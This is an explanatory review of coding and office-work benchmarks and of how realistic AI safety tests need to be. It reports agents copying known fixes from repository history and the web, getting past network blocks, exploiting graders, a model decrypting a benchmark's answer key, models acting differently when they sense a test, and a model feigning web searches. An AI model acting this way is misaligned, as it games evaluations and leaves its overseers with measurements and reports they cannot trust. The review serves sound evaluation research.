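Wu and colleagues instead removed tasks whose repairs were probably in a model's training data. The top leaderboard entry at the time fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. As a share of the original score, the drop shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, each of the ten leading entries lost more than 20% of its score, but these figures are very rough because each entry had at most 25 such tasks left. The removed tasks may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to memorization.

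### Eight months from 23% to 80%

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had built it at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, to address several of Verified's faults. They hoped to discourage commercial developers from training on the code by choosing projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They also bought private code from start-ups.

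The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The original repairs change 107 lines of code on average, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only a line or two. Reviewers added a list of requirements to each request and named any functions the tests rely on. These additions would have prevented the problem with the Pylint task.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that when the benchmark launched in September 2025, GPT-5 had the top score, 23.3%, while most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the top score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

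Better models explain only part of this rise. In one version of their paper, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, scored 41.8% on the same 731 public tasks. About 18 of the 57 points may therefore have come from changes in how people ran the test.

Models had also found the answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that a model in training at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, improved by about 20% on Pro over one weekend. It reached roughly 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. Each task came with the project's recorded history, which included changes made after the bug report, and the model had learned to search it for the repair.

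Poolside removed the later history, but agents then looked for the repair on GitHub. Once GitHub was blocked, some tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, found agents using the history and the network in the same way when it adopted Pro for its public dashboard, as it reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### How much of the score was copying?

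In June 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, published an estimate of how often this happened. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at all 731 public tasks, without telling it which attempts had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. The agent usually found the repair on the web, and less often in the project's history.

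Cursor then sealed the environment by removing the history and blocking nearly all internet access. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | Pro, open | Pro, sealed | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
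| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | Not given | Less than 1 point lower | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The drop in scores understates how common copying was. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of Pro's tasks and copied the repair in 63% of them, or about 400. In the sealed environment, it passed only about 103 fewer tasks. If it had copied the repairs for all 103, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself.

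A later paper, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), describes a leading model that copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them, or about two-thirds. As in Dreadnode's study of hacking challenges, models often looked up answers to problems they could have solved.

Copying still changed the comparison between models. With open access, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by about 15 points on Multilingual, but sealing the environment reduced its lead to 6. More than half of the apparent progress had come from finding answers. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Cursor tested on this benchmark, its own Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last.

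Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with other sellers of coding tools and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code. However, its own model's score fell the most on Pro, which makes the audit more believable. Jain also notes that Cursor used old copies of the tasks, from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from them. He adds that the amount of copying depends on the prompt. Models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

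### The second reversal

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty, based on the tasks and models' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set was faulty and retracted the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

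The two reviews differed most on tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews may have missed faults, because neither covered tasks that the first filter had passed.

Scale AI and Reflection AI then repaired the public set. Dan and colleagues changed 391 tasks and dropped 89, together about two-thirds of Pro. Not all of these tasks were unfair, since more than 200 of the changes only adjusted the grading files. In total, 212 tasks, or 29%, had contradictory or missing requirements, inadequate tests or instructions that revealed too much, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate.

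Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks that seemed hardest were unfair. Engineers repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. No system had solved 18 of them in the earlier tests, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

### Why real repairs make awkward test questions

Most of these faults come from things that are useful in ordinary software work.

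Open-source projects publish their history so that anyone can study or undo a change, but the same history contains the answers to the benchmark's tasks, which a model can see during training or during the test. Keeping an agent away from it makes the benchmark less realistic, because programmers read old changes and search the web. Adams and colleagues don't consider every such search cheating, since recognising that a problem resembles one already solved is an important engineering skill. They prefer clearer rules and checks on how the agent reached its answer.

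People write requests for colleagues who know the project and can ask questions. One Pro task involved listing the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if the application's own name was unreadable, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". None of the earlier systems had passed this task. After Dan and colleagues added the missing detail, all five systems tested passed.

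A request can also reveal too much of the solution. Users who understand a bug sometimes suggest how to fix it. *Cross-Context Verification* cites earlier research that found the solution in the issue's text or comments for 32.67% of successful repairs. The requirements added in SWE-bench Pro sometimes gave away the fix too. In a task from the email program Tutanota, they specified which block of code to change in which function.

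Whoever writes the tests in a pull request is checking one particular repair and already knows how it works. This is why the Pylint tests used a name that nobody else could know. Such tests can also leave much of the job unchecked. For one Pro task, the model had to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

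After two audits, OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models. Taking tasks from real repairs caused many of SWE-bench's problems, and the new benchmarks could avoid this while keeping the large codebases and long tasks of real work. But somebody would have to choose the tasks, and real repairs at least address problems that somebody needed to solve.

### What the scores still told people

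The best score on the original benchmark was about 2% in 2023, and the best on Verified was 80.9% in early 2026. Even together, these corrections explain only a small part of the rise. Verified has fewer impossible tasks, which roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, and disguising the projects lowered scores by at most 14.4 points. Some of the rise also came from better harnesses, but systems built on language models had clearly become far better at repairing software. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the benchmark reflected real progress despite contamination.

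The scores were much less useful for comparing leading models. Scores on Verified rose 6 points in the last six months of progress, which is no more than the smallest loss from disguising the projects. A developer could not tell from such a gain whether its new model was better at programming or had only seen more of the repairs.

Many people who read the scores probably didn't know about these problems. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers who routinely considered benchmark scores when choosing a model. He notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported the SWE-bench Pro score and mentioned evidence of memorization in a footnote. OpenAI also published the overall results of its two audits but not the fault it found in each task, so others could not easily recalculate their scores without the faulty tasks.

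SWE-bench Pro remained in use after the retraction. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a model for scientific work, includes it among its benchmarks, though the developers first changed the official files so that agents could not find fixes in the repository history.

### What has replaced it

The repaired version of Pro is close to saturation for leading models but is still useful for comparing weaker ones. Dan and colleagues tested eleven systems, which scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. On 51 harder tasks, the systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. The researchers chose these tasks partly because models had failed them, so the lower scores don't show how well models do on a typical repair. Sealing the environment also can't stop a model from remembering a repair it saw in training.

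DeepSWE, which Surge AI also used in its coding experiment, has 113 tasks in five programming languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the tasks were checked by experts and come from private code to reduce the risk of contamination. The testing company Artificial Analysis has replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings. But with 113 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

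*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses code that is already public but has experts write new requests, which deliberately leave some details open. It grades answers against a list of criteria. To check for memorization, the researchers compared successful solutions with the original repairs. They found too little similarity for the models to have copied the repairs word for word, though a model could still have remembered the idea behind one.

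Longer projects are harder to pass with a single fix. When *SWE-Marathon* (2026) came out, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of its very large tasks. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of attempts, even though the benchmark's makers had reviewed the tests for such weaknesses.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has tried to fix the grading instead. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build, at about 40 hours per task. The grading is based on what maintainers would accept. By Cognition's own figures, FrontierCode passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

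Developers also increasingly report results on benchmarks that nobody else can see. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. Secret tasks are less likely to leak into training data, and agents can't look up their solutions online. But Poolside, Cursor and CAIS found the problems with SWE-bench Pro only because they could run its tasks, and only OpenAI can check Expert-SWE for tests like Pylint's.

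## How well do scores on realistic tasks predict real work?

A project's maintainers may refuse to merge a repair into the official code even if it passes fair tests. To learn how useful a model's repairs are, we need to know how often maintainers would merge them.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, which are three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

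The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. METR also made allowances for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually require.

Even so, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points lower than the automated score.

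That figure includes a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 27%, the corrected merge rate is about 40%, and the gap falls from 33 points to 20. Without the correction, the average gap across the five models was 35 points.

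The 68% is uncertain because a share based on 47 patches has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. In the example, the corrected merge rate could range from 33% to 49%, still well below 60%.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. It checked a sample of 27 tasks and found a valid patch among the failures on only one. But OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found 75 tasks whose tests were too narrow or too wide. Valid patches may therefore fail more often than in METR's sample, and the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

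### Why they refused, and what a second try might change

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch. Some patches didn't properly fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Others fixed it but broke something else. The mildest complaint was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons why patches weren't mergeable changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures had moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. Test scores alone would have shown Opus 4's improvement but missed most of Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

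METR warns against concluding that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra such instructions when testing it on FrontierCode, the benchmark built around what maintainers would accept. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI told the model to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, but OpenAI gives no score without the instructions, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

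METR also converted both standards into time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds half of the time:

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

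Sonnet 4.5 comes first either way, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. METR considers only the large overall drop reliable, because the estimates extrapolate beyond the benchmark's narrow range of task lengths. The change in order is therefore only weak evidence, though it fits the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code.

These repairs were also small, with the human patches changing about 17 lines on average. In a 2025 comparison of tests with code review, METR's own staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 much harder tasks, where the human patches averaged over 500 lines. A programmer making a large change has many more opportunities to do something the tests don't check, so the gap on small repairs may not hold for large ones.

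### Office work, judged blind

Most jobs have neither maintainers nor tests. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, relies on professionals' blind comparisons instead.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work was digital. Each task came with a professional's finished product to compare with the models' work. An average of five people reviewed each task before it went into the set.

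Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model on each task. Human graders judged attempts at 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

The blinding wasn't perfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Presentation also affected scores. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to check its layouts, and the new prompt raised its win rate by 5 points. A client would care about black squares too, so this partly supports the benchmark. But the score changed even though the model's knowledge hadn't.

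When GDPval came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's results tables for Astra, published in September 2026, don't include GDPval.

GDPval leaves out teamwork, unstated context and the clutter of a real workplace, so a 74% score doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of office work. In its tasks, the worker doesn't have to find the right file among hundreds, remember what the company decided last month or respond to a client's changes. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the public tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write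 once that period is over.

A model's work can also lose a comparison and still be useful. Other professionals reviewed a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated 29% of its products bad or worse, and in 23% of cases they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. Most of the rest were acceptable but not as good as the human's.

### Projects that clients had paid for

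The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives a much less favorable picture. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork for an average of $41 per project. Each project includes the brief, the client's files and the product the freelancer delivered. The original work took an average of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and its median price was $200.

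Three evaluators decide by majority whether the model's product fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects.

Many of the failures were basic. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Some floor plans didn't match the supplied sketches, and a house looked different from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%.

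Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That is much higher than GDPval's 71%, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two people who each approved a random 3% of the products would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every product marked as a success, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate. They expect agreement to fall as the models' work improves and the decisions get harder.

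Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the launch. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human grading, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project.

Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones have up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results, but it hasn't published how much of the gain came from the set-up rather than the models.

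### Why 74% and 4% can both be right

In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74% and the best on RLI was 4%. Both benchmarks use realistic work, compare the model with a professional, and rely on human judges. Someone who had seen only the GDPval score would have a very different idea of what AI could do from someone who had seen only the RLI score.

Brand and Burnham point to two differences. RLI's projects take people longer than GDPval's tasks, and they mostly call for pictures, sound and 3D models, which AI systems handle worse than text. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment in a spreadsheet. An RLI project might be to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate five of their features.

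Task length poorly explains which tasks models can do. On GDPval, models do best on tasks of under two hours and worse as the tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety sorted RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, success didn't fall with length, and if anything it rose slightly. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly. So the time horizon works fairly well for programming but not for this mixture of jobs.

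The kind of work probably matters most. If a model succeeds at 80% of document tasks and 5% of multimedia tasks, it would score 72.5% on a benchmark with nine document tasks for every multimedia task, and 12.5% on one with the proportions reversed. Both scores would be correct averages for different mixes of work. A reader who wants to estimate how the model would do in a job with another mix needs the separate success rates for documents and multimedia.

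The harness had some effect too. Many of RLI's projects involve programs such as Photoshop that don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the researchers had improved the harness considerably.

The prompts and files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks are also public, while RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers could have practised on GDPval more easily. There is no direct evidence that they did, and practice probably doesn't explain most of a 70-point gap.

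### Work that is hard to grade

A task can go into a benchmark only if someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded. This requirement excludes a lot of real work, and the tasks that remain aren't a random sample of it.

The effect is strongest when a program does the grading. APEX-Agents, another benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. About 90% of the answers are plain text, and a language model checks each one against a list of facts. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. This is real legal work, and someone can write down the answer beforehand. The job also includes deciding how to break the news to the client, which nobody can reduce to a list of facts.

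If a third of a job consists of tasks like those in a benchmark, and a model succeeds at 90% of those tasks but only 45% of the others, it will score 90% on the benchmark but be able to do only 60% of the job.

Training could widen this gap. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so developers can most easily train models to do work that a program can check. METR found weak evidence of this. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a far larger standard error.

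Human judges allow a wider choice of tasks, but RLI still covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it needs a client to talk to, and search-engine optimisation because the results take months to appear. They also excluded back-end programming, the code behind a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. Models are relatively good at programming, so this exclusion probably makes them look worse at freelance work than they are.

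In early trials with detailed marking schemes, a design could meet every item and still be something no professional would hand in, so evaluators gave one overall judgement instead.

That is expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the model's. It set the agent's strictness so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%. It then tried the agent on two new models:

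| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order but more than doubled the scores of the new ones. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering one from the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which AI agents are still bad at. The judge had seemed accurate on older models, perhaps because their work was poor enough to judge without a close look.

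GDPval's automatic grader has a milder version of the problem. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert grading. Even with average agreement that close, the grader could still be biased towards particular models, as the RLI judge's results show.

### What a reader can infer

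A good score on realistic tasks is decent evidence that a model can do similar work if someone specifies the work clearly and checks the result. How useful this ability is depends heavily on the checking.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for GDPval. A professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. If w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

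model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, roughly 90 times as fast as a person. But its win rate was 39%, so running the model, reviewing its output and redoing the work when necessary would take about 360 minutes on average. That makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. At these speeds, trying a model saves time only if its output is good enough on more than about 28% of tasks, so GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. At a rate of 74%, the professional would work about 1.8 times as fast.

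This gap may help to explain a result that surprised METR in early 2025, when it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The best models at the time could pass the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. If maintainers would have merged only about half of those patches, the models were much closer to the point where checking their work takes more time than using them saves. METR says only that the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

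The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every bad result, so it leaves out the consequences of mistakes the reviewer misses. Professionals rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 loses about 60% of comparisons, nearly one in 50 of all its products is catastrophic. That rate might be tolerable for slide decks but not in a clinic, and the headline score doesn't reflect the difference.

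The percentage of tasks an AI completes can also differ from the percentage of the total dollar value those tasks represent. The six RLI projects that Manus completed were 2.5% of the benchmark's projects but 1.2% of its total value ($1,720 of $143,991), because Manus succeeded on the less expensive ones.

None of these benchmarks includes the part of a job where someone works out what needs doing, so a score isn't the share of jobs a model could do. A worker may still be needed for that part even if a model can do each of their separate tasks. Brand and Burnham expect that if models saturate all three benchmarks they reviewed, people in these professions will spend less time producing documents and designs and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

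## How realistic should tests of a model's safety be?

Tests of skill benefit from realism because it makes them resemble the work people want done. Safety tests need realism for that reason and also because they measure what a model will do, not just what it can do, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. For example, a safety test might measure whether a model will obey a rule that prevents it from finishing a job.

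Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 tests out of 100, the measured rate is 0.1%. If it also mistakes one real conversation in 20 for a test, it breaks the rules in 9.5% of real conversations, 95 times the measured rate. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model may do things in an apparent simulation that it would not do if it thought someone could get hurt.

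### Can models tell?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask where it came from. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. These scores are the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

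Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The researchers asked each model up to five questions, chosen for that model from a list of 20, because questions that work well on one model can be little better than guessing on another. The list includes a direct question about whether the conversation was an evaluation, and a question about whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world.

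A model can identify a test even when the task is realistic. On transcripts from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 hardly ever answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind the request, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from. It apparently classed the work as practical but still identified the transcripts as coming from a benchmark.

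Small differences between models on this measure mean little. Every model tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, so the mix of real transcripts can change which model looks most aware of being tested. The method also measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, but a model may never consider whether it is being tested while doing a task.

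### What models write and what they recognise

Testers check whether models bring up being tested without prompting by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in a test in up to a third of its runs on some of these tests. Training can make such remarks more common. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite a 2026 post on Apollo's blog, which found that OpenAI's o3 began, during training aimed only at its capabilities, to reason about how it would be graded, so a model can learn to look out for tests without a developer teaching it to.

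The system cards developers publish with new models suggest the problem is growing. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Mythos 5, describes that model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized".

Percentages from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers use different rules for counting a model's remarks about being tested. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a sandbox. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, told their judge model to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure.

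Heidari and colleagues also looked for recognition that models don't put into words. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presented as coming from "a real user" and the other from "an AI evaluator". The average difference in activity within the pairs gives a direction, and a new prompt's position along it measures how test-like the model's internal response is. In all six open models they studied, this measure separated real conversations from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts with the strongest internal signal were not reliably the ones where the model mentioned a test.

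The 0.7 figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from the best of each model's many layers, and some layers did worse than chance. Even so, if a model's chain of thought doesn't mention being tested, testers can't conclude that the model hasn't noticed the test.

### Does recognition change what they do?

Claude Opus 4.6 provided an unusually clear example of a model recognizing a test in early 2026, while taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model began with an ordinary search, inferred from the question's odd structure that it might be part of a test, and then identified the benchmark. The answers were encrypted, but the method and the password were in publicly available code, so Claude wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web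 tool couldn't read the file, it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

The effect on the benchmark score was small. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* reports that a better check found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent setup, the check found 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The case matters for safety testing because the model used its knowledge of the test to decide what to do next.

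A model's written remark about being tested is weak evidence that it changed its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

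Researchers can test for an effect more directly by strengthening or weakening the internal signal while the model works. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which this changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's result from trying this on Opus 4.6. Suppressing the signal modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but had limited effects on other test results.

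Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't treat a situation as a possible test, in which case its safety scores overstate its safety. Or checking for a test may be part of how it detects misuse, and it would run the same check on a suspicious real user. In that case, the intervention removed a safeguard that would also have worked in real use.

This ambiguity can make good results hard to interpret. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra hacking challenges with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to cheat. Astra never took it, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs. That reasoning weakens the result, though it doesn't prove Astra recognised a safety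 test, because a hacking challenge has a grader anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Heidari and colleagues cite another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can avoid artificial prompts by using ones that real people wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

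They compared three signs of awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| When asked, the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| It reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| It writes that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |

On all three, the rebuilt conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. Conventional tests, including private ones, were recognizable as tests from features such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

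If the model from the opening example recognised tests at these rates, a conventional test would show misbehaviour in about 0.1% of cases, and the rebuilt conversations would show it in at least 8.6%, which is close to the true rate.

A realistic-looking test is useful only if its results match what happens after release, and Williams and colleagues checked this. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, their method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

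The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been small differences between the test environment and the live product. A realistic test therefore needs tools that respond as they normally would, as well as real prompts.

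The method is also poor at finding rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a test with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Finding such behaviour requires deliberately putting the model in unusual situations, which makes the test easier to recognise.

Outsiders also lack OpenAI's data. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than guessing but not accurate enough to decide whether a model is safe to release.

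### Making a simulation convincing

Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files, programs and websites. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the outputs that the agent's tools would have returned.

The researchers scored the imitation by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same piece of work and asking which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, GPT-5.4 would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. At first it did so only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. However, GPT-5.4 had also produced the imitations, and a different or stronger model might notice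 flaws that it misses.

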